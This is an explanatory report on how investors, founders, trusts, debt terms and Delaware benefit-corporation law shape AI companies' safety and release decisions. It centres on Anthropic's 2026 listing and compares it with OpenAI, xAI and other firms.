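# Investor pressure and founder authority at AI companies: how chief executives' safety positions meet shareholder interests

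## The conflict and the people in it

A handful of companies build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Several of their chief executives have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, and some have added that developers ought to slow down. The same executives raise enormous sums from investors who expect fast growth. When safety and growth conflict, the outcome depends partly on what the chief executive believes and partly on who can outvote, dismiss, sue or stop paying whom.

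On 19 November 2026, shares in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq. The initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the new shareholders that the company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure. Pacing means slowing work on more capable models so that safety work can keep up.

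Amodei thinks the money helps, because a company in a stronger financial position can better afford to do the right thing. A Reuters profile published that day, *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* in The Straits Times, suggests that a slowdown becomes harder to justify when billions go on computing each year and shareholders seek returns. Both could be right at different times. Cash makes it less likely that Anthropic must rush out a model to pay its bills, but the investors who supplied it paid a price that assumes a great deal of growth.

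### Why outside capital matters so much

Training and running a frontier model takes specialised chips in large data centres, and a developer has to order that capacity well before customers pay for it. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports, from Anthropic's prospectus (the disclosure document for a public share sale), that revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026. But Anthropic had committed to more than $70 billion of computing purchases and leases over the next twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030, and a further $450 billion by 2045.

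Doubling the first-half revenue gives about $33 billion a year, less than half of the coming year's computing bill. The comparison is a little unfair because revenue was growing quickly, with the first half of 2026 bringing in more than three times as much as all of 2025. But the company also has to pay its staff from that revenue, and it had already raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June.

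These bills matter for safety decisions because they are fixed. A chief executive who holds a model back for three months postpones its revenue, but the lease payments are still due on the same dates unless a supplier agrees to change them.

Raising money can also become a race. In a report carried by Euronext, Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, expected the combined demand for money from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX to disrupt capital markets, so that "going early will be a great advantage". Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are less exposed because they can fund much of their AI work from their established advertising and software businesses.

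### Private rounds and public listings

Until November 2026, Anthropic raised its money privately. In a private funding round, a company picks a limited number of investors and negotiates price and terms with them. These investors usually cannot sell their shares easily, so an unhappy investor has to argue with the company or wait for a chance to sell. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) described a $65 billion round in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. If the full $65 billion bought new shares, those investors received a little under 7% of the company.

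A stock market listing lets anyone with a brokerage account buy shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first reviews a registration statement that includes the prospectus. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and described the sale as an option that depended on this review and on market conditions (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared the statement effective on 18 November. Anthropic set the price at $83 a share that evening (Anthropic, 2026).

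After the IPO, the company must publish its accounts regularly, and its share price moves every trading day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $88.91 on the second, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Investors make these trades with each other, so the company receives no money from them. A falling price still matters to the company because its next share sale would raise less and its staff, who own a good deal of stock, become poorer.

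Lawyers interviewed for NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* worried that this would cloud decisions likely to hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, saw a benefit, however. He told the Associated Press in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that he expected the public to learn far more about a listed Anthropic, because investors ask questions and companies have reasons to answer them. Both forecasts were made within days of the listing.

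Alongside its public share sale, Anthropic privately sold $26 billion of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These are strategic investors, meaning they are also suppliers, distributors or competitors of the company. According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, their new shares carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters.

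### Who decides what

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders vote on only a few matters, chiefly who sits on the board of directors and whether to approve big changes such as a merger. The directors supervise the business, and they appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its shareholders.

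A shareholder who is angry about a delayed model therefore cannot order its release or fire the chief executive. But shareholders with enough votes can replace the directors, who can then replace the chief executive. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) treats the choice of directors as normally a matter for shareholders, and this is where Anthropic departs most from custom. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, takes part in choosing a majority of the board.

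The trust has to go through the same steps as a shareholder. Gadinis told Ortutay that it "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors or the management". Trustees who disagree with a decision have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and he doubted they could always remove a majority.

One person can also fill several of these roles. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, is Anthropic's president and chairs the board that supervises its management. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that she also keeps about 3.2% of the Class A shares, which are sold to the public and carry one vote each. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the for-profit company's board, and many of the foundation's directors also sit on that board. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, said that for people in that position "it's hard not to be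 dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

### Authority that votes do not measure

Dario Amodei's personal holding after the sale gives him only 1.6% of Anthropic's total voting power. He also has one vote among the seven members of Founder LLC, the co-founders' company, whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express. He cannot outvote his co-founders, and the board can dismiss him.

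Events at OpenAI three years earlier showed the limits of a board's right to dismiss a chief executive. On 17 November 2023 its directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were unusually free to do so because, as TIME wrote in 2024, OpenAI's structure gave them no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, then pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and much of the staff. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

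The directors had the right to remove Altman and used it, but they could not keep the company running without the people who would follow him out. It is hard to say how much those employees were motivated by loyalty, since they also held valuable equity that his departure endangered. The same mixture of loyalty and financial interest exists on a larger scale at Anthropic. According to NPR, about 5,300 employees there hold an estimated $232 billion of stock, an average of about $44 million each.

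Founders' technical knowledge adds to their authority. Directors learn most of what they know about a model from the people who built it, and at Anthropic co-founders lead the work on computing capacity, science, model architecture and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). To overrule them on whether a model is safe, a board would have to rely in part on evidence they had produced. A founder's reputation also matters, mostly with outsiders. Customers and recruits have come to link Anthropic's promise of safety with Amodei, which makes him harder to remove.

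This authority does not require a founder to be cautious. A founder could use it to withhold a model that investors want released, or to release one despite objections from the company's overseers.

### Three conflicts that look alike

Much of the commentary on Anthropic's listing describes a chief executive who wants time facing investors who want returns. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, Olson (2026) complained that the company seemed to want Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. In October 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying its Mythos models over hacking risks. He gave this estimate in reply to a critic, and outsiders have little way to check it.

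The two sides also overlap, because founders are themselves investors. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, worth about $280 million at the offer price, and still holds a stake that NPR put at more than $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the commitment is voluntary, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

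A company's mission can conflict with its profit even when no investor has complained. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public benefit. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel in 2024, told TIME that having the best model on the market early brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing brings more confidence that the model is safe. This conflict would remain even if outside investors had no votes, because the company would still have computing bills and the founders would still have to decide how much delay it could afford. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly".

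Another conflict is between the chief executive and the body that guards the company's mission, as in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. An independent review cited by Stokel-Walker found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, prompted the chief executive's firing, though people often describe the episode as financial interests prevailing over safety. The crisis is good evidence that such a body can lose to a chief executive whom investors and staff support, even when it has full legal power, but it is weak evidence about what happens when directors object to a particular model.

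Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic's trustees wanted a couple of months of extra tests on a very advanced model and the founders did not, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". No such dispute has become public.

These conflicts are worth separating because protection in one can be a weakness in another. The founders' 50.1% of the votes shields Amodei from impatient shareholders, but in Tallarita's scenario those votes would count against the trustees. Amodei's pledge on listing day has a similar limit. He promised not to give way to people who want him to go faster, but did not say what would happen if the trustees wanted to go slower than he does.

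### Six companies in late 2026

The companies differ a good deal in who could win such a fight. The table's entries for Anthropic are based on Ortutay, and those for OpenAI on Stokel-Walker. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. OpenAI has postponed its listing, which Altman says is to address safety concerns. Ortutay also reports that the few listed PBCs are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, so SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft are not PBCs.

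Special voting shares are common among technology founders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* names Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as one holder. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share classes with Zuckerberg's and Musk's arrangements.

| Company | Legal form | Listed? | Who elects the board | Who has most votes |
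|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | The trust elects three of seven directors and shareholders elect three; the trust nominates the seventh, subject to a board committee's consent | Founder LLC, with 50.1% on general shareholder matters |
| OpenAI | PBC | No | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | The foundation decides on directors; it owns 26% of the equity |
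| SpaceX | For-profit corporation, not a PBC | Yes, since June 2026 | Shareholders | No confirmed figure |
| Meta | For-profit corporation, not a PBC | Yes | Shareholders | Zuckerberg has super-voting shares; no confirmed percentage |
| Alphabet | For-profit corporation, not a PBC | Yes | Shareholders | No confirmed figure |
| Microsoft | For-profit corporation, not a PBC | Yes | Shareholders | No confirmed figure |

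Some of the six companies have invested in others. Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, owns 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, according to Zinner, and Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. At the four companies where shareholders elect the board, no trust or nonprofit can remove directors for neglecting a mission. If the chief executive of one of these four wants to release a model that others think is unsafe, the shareholders who could replace the board would also profit from the model's sale.

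## How investors press a company without outvoting it

Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic. Their shares carry no vote on general matters, but the two companies can still make Anthropic's decisions expensive. An investor can withhold its next payment or demand more in return, and one that also supplies chips can raise their price. In February 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic was under heavy commercial pressure and that its safety work made that pressure harder to bear. Most such pressure works through money a company needs, owes or hopes to earn, without anyone having to give an order.

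### The next funding round

A company that spends more than it earns has to raise more money from investors, who can refuse. They can influence the company without making threats, because a chief executive who expects to raise money next year has a reason to avoid decisions that would put off likely investors. Outsiders will rarely know when a chief executive has avoided a decision for this reason.

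Investors can also stay but pay less for shares. A company valued at $2 trillion has to sell 4% of itself to raise $80 billion, while one valued at $1.5 trillion has to sell 5.3%. Likely buyers of Anthropic's shares lowered their valuations from roughly the first figure to the second in October 2026, after its quarterly revenue growth slowed from over 100% to 45%, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*. Technology shares were falling at the same time, so the slowdown was probably only part of the reason.

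Amodei had described this kind of influence in a message to staff that WIRED obtained in July 2025. He told them that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar because staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf capital, although he disliked the thought of enriching authoritarian rulers. He also worried that the prospect of money in later rounds would give these investors some influence over the company. He planned to see how much they would invest without conditions, and to refuse if they tried to impose any.

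That September, Anthropic announced a $13 billion round whose investors included the Qatar Investment Authority, a state fund, according to cash.ch's *Bewertung von KI-Firma Anthropic bei 183 Milliarden Dollar*. 王's *Anthropic完成130億美元融資 估值近三倍跳至1830億美元* reported that Anthropic had planned to raise $5 billion and that investors were willing to put in as much as $25 billion. Unless Qatar accounted for nearly half of that $25 billion, Anthropic could have filled the round without it. No Qatari demand about Anthropic's models has become public. The memo is good evidence that the need for capital changed whose money Amodei would accept, but much weaker evidence that this need changed a safety decision.

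### Money that arrives in instalments

Investors have more leverage when they promise a large sum and pay it in parts. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but announced that the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured its for-profit business by the end of the year. In September, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) described the unfinished restructuring as a real threat to OpenAI, whose valuation depended heavily on it. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October.

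Under the condition, failing to restructure could cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because OpenAI's management had wanted to restructure before SoftBank signed. The condition probably put the most pressure on the nonprofit's directors, who had to negotiate over their own powers knowing how much money the company could lose if they refused.

Anthropic's investors set conditions tied to chips and sales. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reported that the promised money comes in $5 billion tranches as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Amazon can withhold a tranche even though it has no seat on Anthropic's board and cannot send an observer.

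Google's terms bear more directly on safety decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus and reported that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to missing one.

Broadcom, which makes chips that Anthropic leases, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through convertible notes, debt that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic can use the notes only to pay its quarterly chip rent and never receives cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center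 commitments*.

On the full $42 billion, the extra four percentage points would come to about $1.7 billion a year before compounding. With the discount, each dollar of debt would also buy about $1.18 of shares, at other shareholders' expense. If delaying a model made Anthropic miss a target, these terms would take effect even if nobody at Google or Broadcom objected to the delay.

Anthropic can avoid some of this pressure by not borrowing. It can, but doesn't have to, issue another $77 billion of notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). With enough cash, it can pay the rent itself instead of issuing notes to Broadcom.

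### Computing that Anthropic pays for whether or not it uses it

According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, however much it uses. If its spending with Google falls short, it "must pay Google the difference", according to a draft prospectus described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Amazon's terms are similar. By contrast, Anthropic could end most of its spending with xAI with 90 days' notice.

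At an investor event in November, Amodei called computing power "the deepest business dilemma that the company faces" (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*). Anthropic orders capacity a year or two ahead, so it can easily buy too little to serve customers and develop new models, or so much that it overextends itself. Buying late is also expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, which helped turn an operating profit into a $567 million loss, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

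Reported totals rose quickly during 2026, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because the totals in the documents covered different things. The early figures below come from Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and the October range comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

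| Date | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $54.6 billion | Hosting and computing commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel | Business Standard |
| Early 2026 | Over $417 billion | All long-term commitments | Business Standard |
| September 2026, confidential draft | At least $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners over a decade, about 80% of it fixed | CNA |
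| 26 October 2026, first public filing | $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| 2 November 2026, amended filing | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases through 2045, including some signed after 30 September | CNN Chile |
| Mid-November 2026, latest filing | Nearly $901 billion | All commitments, mostly computing and chips; about $71 billion falls due by 30 September 2027 | Ghaffary and Forgash |

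A supplier's strongest threat is to demand early repayment. Certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease obligations due immediately and limit its use of the $42 billion in notes, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic might therefore lose Broadcom's credit just as those payments came due.

Broadcom would have good reasons to hold back, however, because pushing Anthropic into default would damage Broadcom's own finances. It expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027, and it has guaranteed part of a separate $63 billion deal in which banks and Blackstone finance chips for Anthropic to lease. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe as much as $43 billion. Google is in a similar position. The Decoder reported in spring 2026 that a single Anthropic contract made up more than 40% of the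 future revenue that Google's cloud customers had committed to.

The contracts also don't oblige Anthropic to release anything. Less than a third of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and says that customers want more capacity than it has. If it stopped a training run for safety reasons, it could use many of the same chips to sell more of its existing models. This would reduce the loss, though by less if customers had moved to a rival's newer model.

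### Sales through the investors' own clouds

Many companies buy Claude through the cloud account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. All three providers have invested in Anthropic and sell competing AI models.

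Reuters estimated that the fee was about 16 cents on each dollar in 2025. It may have risen since. Anthropic's fees to all its sales partners grew by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, an increase equal to about 35% of the revenue that came through the three clouds in the later period. This comparison is rough because some of the money may have gone to other partners.

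A cloud provider that sells Claude could raise its fee or steer customers towards its own model. Anthropic warns of the second risk in its prospectus, and adds that the providers can see its prices and commercial terms. But a provider that made Claude hard to buy would risk losing customers, and their other spending, to another cloud. Regulators are also watching the partnerships, which have already drawn antitrust scrutiny.

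These investors would not necessarily want Anthropic to hurry. If Anthropic holds back a model, Google loses some fees and its stake may fall in value, but it may also win customers for its own Gemini models, a benefit that a purely financial investor would not have.

### Employees with shares to sell

Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, and outside investors decide whether to buy and at what price. In August 2025, OpenAI was discussing a sale by current and former employees, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu* reported that OpenAI completed a $6.6 billion share sale that October at a valuation of about $500 billion. Anthropic's September 2025 round consisted entirely of new shares, so staff could not sell in it.

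When employees are about to sell shares, they want the sale to happen on time and at the expected price. If the chief executive announces a long delay for safety reasons a month before the sale, investors may offer less or withdraw, and the colleagues he depends on would lose money. OpenAI's staff had equity at stake when they backed Altman in 2023, and the episode showed how much employees' support can matter.

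After a company goes public, employees can sell their shares on the market once any waiting period ends, so they no longer need an investor's permission, but they also see the share price every day. Employees at Anthropic hold about $44 million each on average, so a 10% fall would lose the average employee $4.4 million on paper, although holdings differ widely between early and recent recruits.

Wealth can also make people more independent. An employee who has already sold a few million dollars of shares can afford to resign over an unsafe release and has less reason to keep quiet than one who has yet to sell, so regular share sales might weaken the financial pressure on staff over time. Anthropic employees who leave for a competitor forfeit a special class of voting stock, as Rijo reported, but those shares carry no claim on profits, so the employees lose influence rather than money.

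### An illustration: what a three-month delay costs

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready at the start of the fourth quarter of 2026 and holds it back until the quarter ends. Its third-quarter revenue, as reported to investors in October, was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Assume that growth would stay at 45% with the new model and fall to 25% without it. The 25% is invented for illustration.

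Revenue would be about $24.4 billion with the model ($16.8 billion × 1.45) and $21.0 billion without it ($16.8 billion × 1.25), so the delay would cost about $3.4 billion. Anthropic's amended filing put third-quarter revenue slightly higher, at $16.96 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, but this barely changes the difference.

The $71 billion due by 30 September 2027 averages just under $18 billion a quarter, so the lost revenue equals about 19% of one quarter's payments. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, which would reduce the loss to about $2.2 billion.

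The delay costs much more if the lost customers don't come back. If revenue grows by 25% in each of the next three quarters with or without the delay, but from a lower base after it, the gap widens every quarter and adds up to about $19.4 billion over the year, or 27% of the payments due. If the new model brings customers back as soon as it is released, the loss stays near the original $3.4 billion.

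The more likely outcome depends on how customers behave. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them could switch to a rival within weeks. They could return as quickly, though a company that has rebuilt its software around another model may not bother. Amodei's complaint that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by delaying Mythos suggests that he takes the possibility of a lasting loss seriously.

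### Do eager investors have any leverage?

This account may exaggerate investors' power, because they have been competing to invest in Anthropic. Investors ordered about six times the shares available in its public offering, and the final price was above the advertised range of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If one fund had withdrawn over a delayed model, another would probably have taken its place.

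The company's cash supports this view. On 30 September Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, together almost as much as the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive $3.9 billion, according to the newsletter thezvi, so it did not depend on the next funding round to keep operating. The listing raised about $79.4 billion more, Hindustan Times reported, and the private sale added $26 billion.

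These sums total about $237 billion. The amended filing put commitments before the end of 2030 at $447.5 billion, of which $69.8 billion, less than a third of Anthropic's total, was due in the year to September 2027. The remaining payments average about $116 billion a year. Even with no revenue, Anthropic could make these payments into early 2029, ignoring wages and every other cost. A delay of a few months would not come close to exhausting its money.

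Lenders have found it harder than shareholders to press Anthropic. When the company was seeking debt around the time of its confidential filing in June, it resisted showing detailed accounts to some potential buyers of $4.6 billion of notes without a Broadcom guarantee, and several declined to invest, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. Few borrowers could refuse such a standard request, but lenders' decisions not to invest will matter more as Anthropic borrows more. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said in a Bloomberg and Reuters report carried by The Business Times that the company had "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations".

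So the objection is largely right about a single delay in late 2026, but less convincing about a slowdown lasting two or three years. Anthropic has signed contracts that make sense only if revenue keeps growing, and it warned in its prospectus that it might need more financing sooner than expected. Eager buyers are also most useful before Anthropic signs a contract, when it can make them compete with each other, and they cannot release it from the revenue targets it has already accepted from Google and Broadcom.

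## What the law lets directors weigh against profit

Shareholders who think a safety decision cost them money can sue the directors who made it. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, directors of an ordinary corporation must serve the shareholders, though judges rarely question how they do it. Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly accept lower profits to benefit the public, but hardly anyone can force them to.

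### The ordinary corporation

The classic case on profit and purpose is Dodge v. Ford, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped his company's special dividends to spend the cash on a bigger factory, more jobs and cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends. But it refused to block the factory, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

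Delaware law similarly combines a strict aim with lenient review. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, restated that directors must try to maximise the corporation's long-term value for its shareholders, and can consider other people's interests only as a means to that end.

Courts usually review directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in what they honestly believed to be the company's interest. To overcome that presumption, a shareholder generally has to show a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence, which Delaware judges treat as close to recklessness. Showing that a decision turned out badly is not enough. Directors can also be liable for waste, but only if the company got practically nothing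 for what it gave up.

This leaves an ordinary board a lot of room to spend money on safety. A dangerous model could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and provoke stricter regulation, so directors can approve months of testing as good for the company's long-run value. They don't have to prove the tests will pay for themselves. The boards of Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft could all defend a delayed release this way.

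Directors would get into trouble if they admitted that a decision was not meant to benefit shareholders. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), the two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, cared more about serving its users than about making money. They adopted a "poison pill", a plan to dilute anyone who bought too many shares, and defended it as a way to protect the site's culture. eBay, which owned 28%, persuaded a Delaware judge to strike the plan down. He would not let directors of a for-profit corporation defend a policy that openly did not aim to increase the corporation's value for shareholders. He did not order Craigslist to charge for more of its advertisements, but eBay had not asked for that.

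The rule is strictest when a company is for sale. Revlon's directors had favoured one bidder partly because it promised to protect the company's debt holders. In 1986 the Delaware Supreme Court held that once the directors had decided to sell, they had to get shareholders the best price.

Shareholders also can't use these duties to demand more caution for the world's sake. In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should consider Meta's harm to the wider economy, because most of its shareholders also own shares in other companies. The court dismissed the claim because directors owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that particular company. An investor who feared that a careless AI company would damage the rest of their portfolio would face the same obstacle.

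### What the benefit statute requires

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires such a company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* Two directors who disagreed about releasing a model could both appeal to this stated benefit, one citing the word "responsibly" to hold it back and the other arguing that humanity benefits from Anthropic staying at the frontier.

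Section 365 requires directors to balance this benefit with the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects. It sets no weights for these interests, so a board could put profit first in one decision and safety first in the next.

The same section protects directors from suits over how they balance these interests. It treats them as having met their duties to shareholders and the corporation if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook read the quoted words as a test for waste, a standard plaintiffs almost never meet.

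Section 365 also limits what directors might have to pay in damages. Many Delaware companies have a charter clause that frees directors from damages for carelessness, though such a clause can't cover bad faith or disloyalty. A failure to meet the balancing requirement counts as neither unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict unless it would in an ordinary corporation. An Anthropic co-founder who owns shares could therefore count as disinterested when voting on whether to release a profitable model.

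Section 366 requires a statement to shareholders at least once every two years. It must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board uses to measure progress, factual information on the results and an assessment of the company's success in meeting the objectives. The board sets the objectives and standards itself. The law doesn't require an outside audit or publication, though a company can commit itself to both in its charter or bylaws.

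### Who can sue, and how much stock they need

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Section 367 normally requires them to own at least 2% of the shares, alone or as a group. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. An ordinary corporation has no such minimum for suits shareholders bring on its behalf, according to an online casebook on H2O.

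At Anthropic the $2 million figure applies. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put the company's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, and 2% of that is $30 billion. At the offer price of $83, the number of shares a plaintiff needs is

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares.

The statute values the shares on the day the suit begins, so the number needed changes with the share price. At $88.91, the closing price on the second day of trading, about 22,500 shares would be enough.

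Many people at Anthropic could meet this threshold alone. The average employee's holding is about 22 times the minimum, although unexercised stock options would not count. Going public made it much easier for Anthropic's shareholders to sue over the company's public benefit, because a plaintiff previously needed 2% of the whole company. OpenAI's shareholders still need 2%, which was worth $10 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion.

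Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but members of the public can't sue the board for balancing that benefit badly against profit. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company. Someone harmed by a model might still have an ordinary claim for the injury. A member of the public could buy $2 million of shares and sue as a shareholder, but most people can't afford that.

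State officials have a larger role when a charity is involved. Fortune (2025) described petitions asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. The benefit statute gives no comparable role to anyone outside the company.

### Leaving the form: xAI

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Until 2020, Delaware required a supermajority of shareholders to approve this, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). Now the usual procedure for changing a charter applies. The board proposes the amendment, and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger share. Shareholders who want to drop the public benefit therefore need the board's cooperation, and at Anthropic the trust takes part in choosing most of the board.

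Elon Musk's xAI gave up a similar legal status without much notice. It incorporated in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the law was stricter than Delaware's in one respect. According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and had to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites state records showing that the company gave up the status in May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI.

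A year later, Fortune still named xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. Mondaq's *From Algorithms To Altruism*, a legal commentary written after a funding round valued xAI at $50 billion, discussed at length what the status meant for investors, as if xAI still had it. It is hard to say whether the status ever affected a decision at xAI, but this legal commitment probably put little pressure on the company if xAI could drop it without commentators noticing for a year.

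### A three-month delay under both forms

Suppose a board holds back a finished model for three months because testers found it could help hackers break into hospitals, and the delay costs the company $3.4 billion in revenue, the earlier estimate for a delay at Anthropic.

If the company is an ordinary corporation, its directors could record that a serious attack would cost it more than the delay, through lawsuits and lost customers. A shareholder who challenged this in court would almost certainly lose, because the business judgment rule covers such forecasts even when they are wrong. A sensible company lawyer would advise the directors not to write that they expected shareholders to be permanently worse off and accepted this to protect patients, because that would weaken their legal position.

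Directors of a public benefit corporation could record that reason. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that the board might not resolve conflicts in shareholders' favour, CNA reported. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could still sue, but a complaint about lost revenue alone would probably fail. Cook reasoned that plaintiffs who claim a board was uninformed have to address all three of the interests it must balance, and shareholders' money is only one of them. His case concerned a sale of control. Another judge might treat a product delay differently, but would most likely defer to the board even more.

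Suppose instead that the safety team asks for three more months and the directors refuse. The statute also protects their decision to release the model if they have read the warnings, considered the danger to patients, and have no conflict of interest. They could argue that the revenue will pay for safety research. That argument may be weak, but a judge could dismiss the case without agreeing with it.

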